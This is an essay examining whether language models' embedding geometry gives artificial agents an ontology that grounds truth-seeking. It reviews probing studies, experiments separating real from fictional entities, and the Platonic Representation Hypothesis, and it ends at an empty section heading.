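# Whether learned representations can ground truth-seeking in artificial agents

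## The argument from embeddings and the terms it uses

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represents each word, image patch or other piece of data as a list of numbers called a vector or an embedding. Each embedding is a point in a space of many dimensions, and training tends to put related items at nearby points. Some writers argue that if the arrangement of the points reflects how things in the world are related, then a trained model already has a stock of things and kinds of things to reason about, and an artificial agent that uses the model has a starting point for finding out what is true. *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), for instance, treats a set of close embeddings as a piece of common-sense knowledge.

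The argument from embeddings belongs to the epistemology of AI, the study of what AI can contribute to knowledge and understanding. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) says that philosophers have not yet fully established this field, and he leaves open whether AI is only a tool for human knowers or could itself become a knower. The argument is relevant to the second possibility.

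### How a transformer places a word

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table, and that row is the token's starting vector. In a real model the row holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the next step.

Suppose the first number rises with a word's connection to water and the second with its connection to money. (The axes of real models rarely have such tidy meanings.) Let *river* be (2, 0), *savings* (0, 2) and *bank* (1, 1). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Bank* starts with a cosine of 0.71 to both other words, so it is equally close to each.

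The model then updates each vector using the tokens around it, through an operation called attention. To update *bank* in the phrase *river bank*, the model scores each token in reach, here *river* and *bank* itself. In this toy version the score is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is 2 for both tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Since the scores are equal, each weight is 0.5. The weighted average of the two vectors is (1.5, 0.5), and the model adds this to the old vector for *bank* to get (2.5, 1.5). The cosine with *river* rises to 0.86 and the cosine with *savings* falls to 0.51. In *savings bank*, the same steps give (1.5, 2.5), which is closer to *savings* than to *river*.

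A real transformer does not compare the vectors directly. It multiplies each one by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, and the update for token i is

x_i(new) = x_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the weights a_ij add up to 1 over j. Many such operations run side by side with different matrices, a further small network processes each vector on its own, and the whole sequence repeats over many layers. A language model finally converts a vector into a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts all the numbers, in the table and in the matrices, to raise the probability of the tokens that do come next.

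"Embedding" can mean the fixed starting vector or the vector after context has altered it, and studies of a model's geometry may measure either. Grindrod argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that the way a transformer alters vectors according to context yields a philosophical theory of how context affects meaning.

Nothing in this procedure refers to rivers. When the data are text, the only training signal is which token follows which. The idea that this could be enough to capture meaning is older than neural language models. It is known as the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. *What Large Language Models Know* explains that the hypothesis comes from structural linguistics before Chomsky, and that word embeddings turn it into something a machine can compute. *Tuesday* ends up near *Wednesday* because people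 write much the same words around both. One dispute is whether that amounts to information about days of the week or only about the word habits of people who write about them.

### What it is to have an ontology

In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what exists. In *On What There Is*, Quine (1948) asked how to tell what someone who accepts a theory must take to exist, and argued that names are a poor guide. A person can deny that Pegasus exists without implying that the name refers to something, because a description can replace the name, as in "nothing is the winged horse that Bellerophon captured". Speakers commit themselves to the existence of things by using words like "something", which logicians write with a bound variable ("there is an x such that ..."). A theory is committed to exactly those entities that its variables must range over for its statements to be true.

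"Some dogs are white" can be rewritten as "there is an x such that x is a dog and x is white". For this to be true, there must be white dogs, but there need not be entities such as doghood or whiteness. In "Some zoological species are cross-fertile", however, the variable ranges over species, so anyone who affirms the sentence is committed to species as abstract entities, unless someone can find a paraphrase that avoids them.

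This test applies to statements that somebody affirms, and a table of vectors contains none. *Centaur* has an embedding just as *horse* does, and the embedding's position alone does not settle whether centaurs exist. Quine also said explicitly that the test shows only what must exist for a doctrine to be true. He thought people should decide what actually exists much as they choose a theory in physics, by adopting the simplest scheme that fits their experience. On that view, an ontology is partly a product of inquiry, which is in tension with the idea that an agent acquires an ontology before it begins to look for the truth.

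Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, applied a test related to Quine's to ChatGPT 3.5. They noted that "ontology" can mean a document that lists categories, a person's or group's conception of some domain (such as Galen's conception of human anatomy), or the categories that a part of reality actually has. They argued that a language model has no ontology in any of these senses. On their account, it has no access to reality beyond its training documents and keeps no copy of the ontologies among them. They also said that small changes to a prompt can produce contradictory sentences, which they took to show that the output does not reflect a single conception.

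Köhler and Neuhaus therefore studied the text instead. By their definition, a text is committed to things of kind K if and only if it logically entails that Ks exist. Taken literally, this would commit ChatGPT's text to every kind one could name, because the text was contradictory and in classical logic a contradictory text entails everything. In one session ChatGPT classed national flags as having both physical and abstract characteristics, and later as physical and not abstract. In practice Köhler and Neuhaus kept the categories that turned up consistently across varied questions, which is sensible but means that the definition played a smaller part in their analysis than it appears to. Their denial also rests on what one early chatbot wrote and on general points about training. They did not examine the model's internal vectors, which is where the ontology lies according to the argument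 from embeddings. In that argument, an ontology is a conception in roughly the sense in which Galen had one, namely the individuals, kinds and relations that a system treats as there to be described.

### Categories, beliefs and knowledge

A system needs more than categories to have beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. Only propositions are true or false. He also distinguishes both from attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing. If researchers find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, they still cannot tell whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If they find a complete proposition, the system might believe it, have it as a goal, or suppose it as part of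 conditional reasoning. Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, so someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

A defender of embeddings could reply by drawing on Chalmers, who counts map-like representations, such as a mouse's map of the places around it, as attitudes in an extended sense, because a map can be accurate or inaccurate without containing any sentences. An embedding space could be regarded as a map of this kind. If it places dogs nearer to wolves than to teapots, it is accurate if dogs really are more like wolves. That seems a fair point, but a map of resemblances leaves out most of what an inquirer wants to know, such as whether a particular dog bit a particular postman.

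Knowledge asks for more than belief, and philosophers disagree about what. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. In their terms a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. A stricter notion of belief also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim, and nothing that rules it out. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but offers Hamburg when the wording changes, fails the stricter test. (No person passes it in full either, since nobody believes every consequence of what they believe.) Knowledge might then be:

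- true belief in the strict sense;
- true belief with a justification;
- something basic that has no analysis, which for a model would mean some identifiable store of known claims;
- true belief that arises from aiming at the truth;
- true belief that also leads to correct predictions on related matters.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, and found that the two professions favoured different definitions of knowledge. A reader therefore learns little from the claim that a model "knows" the Earth is round unless the writer specifies which definition is meant.

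### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, one can reconstruct the argument so that each step can fail on its own:

1. A trained model places things in a space whose geometry reflects how they are related.
2. That geometry comes from the world, and not only from the text or the network design.
3. So the model has an ontology that is about the world.
4. An agent with such an ontology has the basis it needs for seeking truth.

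Premise 1 is a claim about what is inside a model, so researchers can test it by looking for categories there. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to find out whether some information can be read from them. *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022) used probes to look for a foundational ontology, a scheme of the most general classes of things.

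Premise 2 concerns where the geometry comes from. A model could place *unicorn* near *horse* because of how people write about them, and not because of anything about actual animals. If independently trained networks with different designs and training data arrange the same items similarly, the quirks of one design or one body of text cannot fully explain the similarity. It might arise because the data describe the same world, or because people describe the world in similar ways.

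*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects premises 2 and 3. It disputes OpenAI's account of why language models produce confident falsehoods, and argues that transformers model text rather than the world and encode no objects, facts or truth conditions. On this view, they evaluate how likely a token is, never whether a proposition is true. The training task does not establish this, because a network that predicts tokens could build various internal structures to do so, and researchers can examine which ones it builds. The paper is right, however, that fluent prediction alone does not show that a network represents the world.

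The word "so" in premise 3 assumes a further step, from *coming from* the world to being *about* it. Tree rings come from wet and dry years, and a botanist can read the weather off them. But when disease thins a ring, the ring is not mistaken about the rainfall, as a representation of the rainfall could be. Philosophers use "grounding" for whatever link makes a representation about one thing in particular. (In the phrase "grounding truth-seeking", it means giving truth-seeking a basis.) Attempts to translate between the embedding spaces of different models test premises 2 and 3. If a method can match two spaces by their shape alone, the shape carries a good deal of information, but this leaves open whether shape is enough to make a vector about rivers.

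Premise 4 is the step from having an ontology to being able to inquire. If "basis" means only that a truth-seeker needs an ontology, the premise is plausible, because an agent with no categories could not frame a hypothesis. It is much less plausible on the stronger reading, that an ontology is all a truth-seeker needs. The objection to the premise is that a shared ontology is too weak a standard for intelligence, because two agents could divide the world into the same kinds of things and still differ completely in how well they judge which claims about those things are true.

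### Tracking the truth and seeking it

A good thermometer tracks the truth about temperature because its reading varies reliably with how warm the room is. It does not seek the truth, because it does nothing to make its readings more accurate and does not respond to evidence that they are wrong. It is also possible to seek the truth without having it. Some of the eighteenth-century chemists who explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston were careful experimenters looking for the truth, but they were wrong about burning. Chemists corrected the error partly by removing phlogiston from their ontology, the set of things they took to exist. A truth-seeker must therefore sometimes give up part of its ontology, and even a good set of fixed categories does not provide a way to do that.

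Writing about AI often blurs this distinction. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information environment around it. Pursuing such goals is close to truth-seeking. Yet they also hold that a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, provided it reliably tracks the truth, because they think what matters for safety is how such systems affect people. They acknowledge a narrower kind of epistemic agency, questioning one's own beliefs, and report that scholars dispute whether AI systems have it. Premise 4 is about an agent of this narrower kind.

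Developers have also taken an interest in this ideal. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for uncertainty calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning, and describes honesty as partly "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". In the terms used here, refusing to deceive yourself belongs to seeking. The constitution sets this norm for the models but is not evidence that they meet it.

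Four lines of evidence test premise 4. The most direct is the debate over whether a shared ontology is too weak a standard for intelligence, since it concerns what the premise leaves out. Studies of whether models represent which claims are true, as well as which things exist, test the capacity to judge propositions. A positive result would show that models track the truth, but not whether they seek it. Work on search agents, which look for information on their own, tests whether they can find evidence, including evidence against their current view, and weigh it by how far its source deserves trust. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a model is right, matters throughout.

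The remaining capacity is belief revision. Work on language models and research agents tests this capacity, as well as the claim that present agents are not truth-seeking. Revising a belief also means changing whatever depends on it. An agent that learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has changed clubs should also reconsider which league he plays in and which country he lives in.

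## Categories of things found inside transformer models

Premise 1 holds that the geometry inside a trained model reflects how things are related. The computer engineer Mostafa Haghir Chehreghani went much further in *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that a generally intelligent machine needs an intelligent world to act in and that embeddings can provide one.

### The embeddings world

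Chehreghani's "embeddings world" consists of vectors that developers compute once, with a general-purpose training task, and that many programs then reuse. For a picture and a paper lying on a table, it would contain a vector for each of the three objects and another vector, called a connector, for the relative position of each pair. Training would give similar arrangements similar connectors. He expects such vectors to eventually form an almost exhaustive model of our world. Fairly simple algorithms could then solve many tasks, because most of the work would already have been done in computing the embeddings.

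The proposal is partly a reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers cannot match human intelligence because they have no bodies and are not situated in the world. Chehreghani answers that an agent in the embeddings world is situated. The agent is itself a set of vectors, each object's vector gives it a kind of body, and connectors fix where the agent is relative to everything else. This gives the agent a location in a model, but Dreyfus was asking for contact with the things modelled. If somebody moves the paper to the floor, the old connector remains until a sensor or a person supplies a new one. Chehreghani wants developers to keep updating the vectors but leaves the technical details for later.

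Krzanowski and Polak (2022) argue in *The meta-ontology of AI systems with human-level intelligence* that the ontological commitments of a human-level system should concern what exists outside it, not its own data structures. The test of its ontology is then whether the system can deal with real things. By that standard, one would judge the embeddings world by whether a robot that relies on it can find the paper.

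Chehreghani's account of common sense has a more basic problem. He suggests that the vector for *water* is close to the one for *downward* and far from the one for *upward*, and that this closeness captures the fact that water flows downward, but he reports no measurements of these distances. Opposites also tend to occur in similar contexts, so in vectors learned from text, *upward* may well be about as near to *water* as *downward* is. He also gives the example that a knife cuts cheese but cheese does not cut a knife. The distance between *knife* and *cheese* is the same in both directions, so closeness alone cannot express which one cuts. A connector could, but then the knowledge is in a representation of the relation, not in the distance between the two things.

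### Probing for the most general classes

Chehreghani's proposal included no experiment. In the same year, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas looked for categories in existing models in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*. They took their classes from DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, which was designed to capture the categories implicit in language and human reasoning. Such a scheme separates objects, events and qualities. A car is an object because the whole car is present at noon and still present at one o'clock. A car race is an event because its first lap is over before its last begins. The particular red of the car is a quality because it cannot exist without the car.

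The experiment used six narrower classes:

- socially constructed persons (*baby*);
- cognitive events (*trusted*);
- geographical objects (*hemisphere*);
- biological objects (*ventricle*);
- functional objects that are not agents (*car*);
- information objects (*appendix*).

Under DOLCE, five of these would be objects and one would be an event. None is a quality, so even perfect scores would have left at least some of DOLCE's top-level categories untested.

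Jullien and colleagues tagged the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English prose, using an existing tool that maps entries in the WordNet dictionary to DOLCE classes. They kept one tagged word per sentence, checked the labels by hand, and ended up with 460 examples of each class, 2,760 in all. The models they studied were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, transformers from 2018 and 2019 that are very small by present standards.

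A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a vector's numbers to pick out a class. In the toy space where *river* is (2, 0) and *savings* is (0, 2), the first number minus the second is positive for *river* and negative for *savings*, and a probe would learn that rule from examples. With six classes, it learns one sum for each and assigns the vector to the class with the highest sum. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, which can find more complicated boundaries between classes. It can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so a high score may reflect the probe's flexibility rather than anything about the model.

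Jullien and colleagues therefore trained 50 probes of varying complexity for each model and task, then repeated the training with random labels. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In the first task, the probe received an average over the vectors for a word and its example sentence. In the second, it received only the word's own vectors, which reflected its context. In the third, it predicted whether a proposed class was correct.

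| Task | Chance | Best non-linear probe | Same probe, random labels | Best linear probe | Same probe, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class from word and sentence | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Class from the word's own vector | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Is the proposed class correct? | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The most convincing result is the linear probe's score of 0.62 on a word's own vector, because the probe is simple and did much worse on random labels. BERT large shows why the random-label control matters. A non-linear probe scored 0.53 on its word vectors, three times chance, but also scored 0.45 on random labels.

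Jullien and colleagues got the paper's headline accuracy of about 90% by a different procedure, fine-tuning the whole network on 60% of the labelled examples, which changed its weights to fit the classes. This result shows how readily a transformer can learn the categories, but it is poor evidence that the network encoded them beforehand. The probes had only 552 training examples, which may have lowered their scores. Even so, these early models seem to have encoded the classes only partially, which is modest support for premise 1.

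### Information that can be read and information that a model uses

A successful probe shows that a model's vectors contain information about a category, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose one number in each vector records whether a word refers to an event, but every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could read the number perfectly, but changing it would not affect the model's predictions. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

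Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing the model's internal representation of it and observing the output. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an example from 2017, when Radford and colleagues trained a pre-transformer network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked the reviewer's sentiment, although the network was trained without the star ratings. That unit alone predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote correspondingly favourable or hostile reviews, which showed that it used the unit to generate text.

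Probe accuracies can also mislead when the test is too easy. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reviews a well-known claim from 2021 that probes could read the changing states of objects in a story, such as their locations. Later work found that trivial cases accounted for most of that accuracy. The 2026 paper's own tests suggest that sufficiently large models do track such changes, and more accurately than people. The 2021 claim may therefore be right about later models, but the early probe scores were weak evidence for it.

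### Phlogiston and oxygen

Even a model that encodes categories well and uses them would probably represent *oxygen* and *phlogiston* similarly. Chemists wrote about both in connection with burning, breathing, air and the heating of metals. Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen, called the gas "dephlogisticated air". Training on such texts would tend to put the two words near each other and near *combustion*. A good probe for DOLCE classes would presumably classify both as physical substances.

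Assigning a word to a category specifies what sort of thing it would refer to, but not whether that thing exists. It would be correct to categorize both oxygen and phlogiston as substances rather than events or pieces of information, even though only oxygen exists. The evidence for this came from experiments, such as those showing that metals get heavier when they burn, which is expected if they take something up from the air but not if they only give something off.

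Training text that contains writers on both sides of the dispute adds a further complication. Andreas tested a small version of this with an artificial encyclopedia in which some authors believed one set of propositions, others believed a different set, and a third group believed both. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their documents without naming the authors. A linear probe on the network's internal state halfway through a document identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions in 89% of cases. He concluded that we should expect such a network to model the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating, but should not expect the network as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition.

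A language model might treat phlogiston as real when it continues a treatise from 1770 and as an error when it continues a modern textbook, since predicting both texts well requires this. The model would then have no single ontology, because what it treats as real would depend on the context.

### Real, fictional and unknown entities

More recent studies have looked for something closer to a judgment about whether a thing exists. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can then check when each direction is active.

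*Do I Know This Entity?* tested a language model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each direction found in the model's activations was scored by the fraction of known entities that activated it minus the fraction of unknown ones. Across all four types, some directions were active almost exclusively for one group, most clearly in the middle layers. For example, *Michael Jordan* activated a "known" direction and the misspelt *Michael Joordan* activated an "unknown" one.

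Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the model used these directions. When they added the "unknown" direction to the vectors, the smaller chat model refused almost all of the 100 questions of each type. When they added the "known" direction, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The directions therefore affect what the model does, which the 2022 probes could not establish.

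The "known" and "unknown" directions measure familiarity, though, rather than existence. Songs released after the training data ended tended to activate the "unknown" directions, even though those songs exist. Conversely, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same method, gives Harry Potter as an example of a known entity. A test of existence therefore has to include famous fictions as well as names that nobody has used. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two because a model's training data probably includes Quahog, a town from American television, but does not include a newly invented word.

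Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, using 50 real entities (Marie Curie, penicillin), 49 fictional ones (Sherlock Holmes, Narnia) and 47 that they made up and could not find on the web (Orrenhaus Labs, the Treaty of Vellmoor). They gave models openings such as "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word, averaging over seven wordings and several system prompts. In a check on 120 of the entities, Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave "real" an average of 91% of the two words' combined probability for real entities, 6.5% for famous fictions and 5.7% for made-up names. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 92%, 8% and 21%.

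The contrast with famous fictions is more informative because the real entities on the list are all well known. Familiarity alone could separate Marie Curie from a made-up name, but it could hardly separate her from Sherlock Holmes. However, the numbers somewhat overstate the separation, because Nutter and colleagues kept only wordings that separated the groups well and dropped five entities that Llama misjudged. One of the eight wordings they rejected, "In truth, Narnia is", with the endings "real" and "not real", produced no separation at all, and a robust judgement about existence should not depend so much on wording.

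They also looked inside the models with probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated topics, such as translations and cities. When they applied these probes to statements that an entity exists, the average reading in Qwen was 76% for real entities and 45% for made-up ones. This gap of about 30 points is much smaller than the 87-point gap in the model's answers. A reading of 45% also looks more like uncertainty than a judgment that the entity does not exist.

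The separation was easy to damage. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents about the behaviour of an imaginary AI system, a subject unrelated to the entities on the list. In Qwen, the share for "real" rose to 60% for made-up names and 53% for famous fictions, while real entities stayed at about 91%. Harry Potter went from 1% to 55%. The internal probe readings changed differently, falling to 60% for real entities and rising only to 50% for made-up ones. Either the answers and the probes measured different things, or fine-tuning changed the vectors enough to make the old probes less reliable.

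Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar effect with a smaller Qwen model and 24 entities in each group. Fine-tuning on documents that asserted a single false fact damaged the model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones. A model trained on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt, kept most of that ability. Learning about new things does not always cause this damage. When Nutter and colleagues inserted their documents before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the share for "real" on made-up names was only 5 points higher than in a comparison model. They suspect that fine-tuning a finished assistant disrupts what post-training taught it.

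Nutter and colleagues' list includes no substances that scientists once proposed and later rejected, such as phlogiston. "Real or fictional" would be an awkward question about phlogiston, since nobody invented it for a story. The list also includes no real things that a model has never encountered. The experiments show that models can distinguish well-known things from well-known fictions and from meaningless names, which is easier than working out whether a seriously proposed substance exists.

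### Whether relations carry what categories leave out

A defender of premise 1 can accept the phlogiston example and reply that it covers only the part of the geometry that encodes categories. The premise concerns how things are related, and categories are just one kind of relation. *Oxygen* has learned connections to an atomic number, to water and to industrial suppliers, while *phlogiston* has connections to *obsolete theory* and to the chemists who refuted it. If a model encodes those connections, it has information about existence even though it puts both words in the same category.

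*Contrastive Projection* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent what they have learned about a particular person, not only the category of persons. The method uses a model's own output step to convert its intermediate vectors into words, then compares the results for a real person's name and a matched invented one. *Nikola Tesla* produced "alternating", as in alternating current, while the invented *Helena Brandström* produced only pieces of her own name. The vectors also differed more between a real and an invented name than between two real ones, but the paper treats this as only suggestive because the names differed in length.

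Something can have a rich set of associations without existing. Harry Potter has many, and he differs from Tesla in that some of them lead to a novelist and a series of books. The reply therefore works only if a model represents particular relations, such as *is a character in* or *was refuted by*, and draws the right conclusion from them. Closeness between representations is not enough, for the same reason that it could not settle whether the knife or the cheese does the cutting.

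Models do not always treat invented things as nonexistent. *Contrastive Projection* found that a model predicted a specific height for the invented Mount Silverhorn with almost as much confidence as for the real Mount Cook. The earlier *Shared Imagination* (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions about invented academic concepts. Many models could recognise a description as fictional when asked directly, but they were much less likely to choose "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist" when it was offered as an answer.

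Even a model that used these relations perfectly would depend on people having already settled the question. In a model trained only on chemistry written before 1770, the vector for *phlogiston* would be connected to burning, metals and respected chemists, but not to any refutation. The geometry would accurately reflect the chemistry of the time, so an agent would have to do an experiment, such as weighing a metal before and after heating it, to discover the mistake.

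## Independently trained models that come to represent data alike

Premise 2 holds that a model's geometry comes from the world, not only from the text or the network design. Researchers can test part of this by comparing models that have little in common, such as one trained on photographs and one trained on text.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and learn more tasks, whatever their design, training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, the shadows are the training data, and better models recover more of the reality that casts them.

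The hypothesis is that models are becoming alike and that they are approaching reality rather than, say, a shared human outlook. Measurements provide evidence on the first claim, but for the second, Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a mathematical argument about a simplified world.

### Comparing the neighbours of five items

Nobody can compare the vectors of two models number by number, because the models may use vectors of different lengths and their axes do not correspond. Huh and colleagues instead compared each model's kernel, the table of similarities between every pair of items:

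K(i, j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j),

where f(x_i) is the model's vector for item i. If all vectors have length 1, the entries are cosines. Rotating the whole space changes every vector but leaves this table as it was. To compare an image model with a language model, the researchers treat a picture and its caption as the same item.

Their main measure depends only on which items are close together. It finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, calculates the fraction that the two lists share, and averages this fraction over all items. Identical lists give a score of 1.

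Suppose five captioned pictures show a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car and a bus, and every vector has length 1 and lies in a plane, so its angle describes it fully. The image model puts the dog at 0°, the wolf at 10°, the cat at 25°, the car at 80° and the bus at 95°. The language model puts the dog at 0°, the cat at 10°, the wolf at 30°, the bus at 70° and the car at 85°. The table lists each item's two nearest neighbours, nearest first.

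| Item | Image model | Language model | Shared fraction, k = 1 | Shared fraction, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 0 | 1 |
| Car | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bus | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With n items, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which for five items is 0.25 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2. Both models group animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, but they differ on which animal is most like a dog. A smaller k tests finer distinctions like this one, so the score depends a good deal on the choice of k.

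### What the original measurements found

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved more of a separate set of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker models' representations differed from one another.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, with k = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the scores reached only about 0.16, which means that the best-aligned models shared between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours on average. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts the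 score expected by chance at about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and full agreement is noise or a real difference.

The vision model CLIP aligned especially well with language models, but it had learned from images together with their captions, so the two did not converge independently. DINOv2 is a fairer comparison because it learned from images alone. Huh and colleagues also found that longer captions raised the alignment scores, which suggests that some of the disagreement arises because short captions leave out much of what is in the picture.

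"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can represent a street in countless ways, but fewer of those ways also let it count the cars and read the signs. The second is capacity. If one representation is best for a set of tasks, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

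These hypotheses seem plausible to me as explanations of why models would become alike, but none of them requires the data to be true. Predicting chemistry texts from 1770 is also a demanding task, and it would narrow the options towards representations that fit phlogiston theory.

### A learner in an idealised world

The mathematical argument is meant to connect convergence to reality. Huh and colleagues modeled the world as a sequence of discrete events. Each type of data records the events through its own observation function, which gives each event one observation that no other event shares. Two observations co-occur if they fall within some window of time.

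A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell which ones co-occurred and which ones somebody put together at random. It learns vectors whose dot product gives the log odds that a pair co-occurred. If a share p of the pairs co-occurred, Bayes' rule gives the correct log odds for observations a and b:

log [P(co-occurred | a, b) / P(random | a, b)] = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)].

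Here P(a, b) is the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of a and b. The first term on the right is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The other term is the same for every pair. A perfect learner therefore satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant.

For example, suppose lightning and thunder each make up 10% of observations, and 4% of co-occurring pairs consist of lightning and thunder. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 10% × 10% = 1%. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.04/0.01) = log 4, or about 1.39, compared with 0 for unrelated events.

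Because each event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures co-occur as often as the events do, and so do the descriptions. The PMI is therefore the same for events, pictures and descriptions. An image learner and a text learner will end up with the same kernel apart from a constant, and this kernel will describe something true about the events.

The result holds only with unlimited data, perfect training, and a PMI table that dot products can reproduce. Huh and colleagues prove that dot products can reproduce the table if the world is smooth enough, but their condition is strict. No two different events may co-occur more often than chance, and all the rates must be close together. Lightning and thunder would violate this condition. It is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect it can be relaxed.

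I think the one-to-one observation functions are a bigger problem for premise 2. Under these functions, two different events can never produce the same report, so a true report always differs from a mistaken one. In our world, a chemist can write "the metal gave off a substance" after an experiment in which it took one up, and the same words would be true of some other experiment. The derivation shows that learners can recover facts about the world from faithful records, but not how they would recover them from a mixture of faithful and mistaken ones.

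Huh and colleagues say that their proof covers only one-to-one observations. Their examples of what it doesn't cover are watching a total solar eclipse, which language may never fully convey, and belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to photograph. They suggest that in such cases the information that two types of data share will limit how closely the models can align.

Even in the ideal case, the kernel contains only information about how pairs co-occur. PMI is symmetric, so a high value for lightning and thunder does not show which causes the other.

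### How fine-grained the agreement is

A collection of 1,024 pictures is sparse. If it contains only two cars, two models may agree that the cars are nearest neighbours simply because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with much larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, increasing the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million reduced the score from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

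Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a car. In a large collection, the image model's nearest neighbour can be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is an equally reasonable match, a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When they increased k along with the collection, taking the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that image and language models share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. They also found that, among recent language models, alignment with vision levels off as ability increases, and that richer captions do not produce fine-grained agreement.

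Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall in the score comes at least partly from a change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a large collection are much closer than the ten nearest in a small one. As they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score for pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the score hardly changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random training seed.

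That control shows that a larger collection does not destroy agreement between models that organise things alike. Instead, it exposes a disagreement about close neighbours that the small collection was too sparse to reveal. So I don't think the two papers conflict much on what the models share. As in the example with five items, the models agree much more on how to separate animals from vehicles than on which animal is most like a dog.

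### Whether the overall arrangement converges

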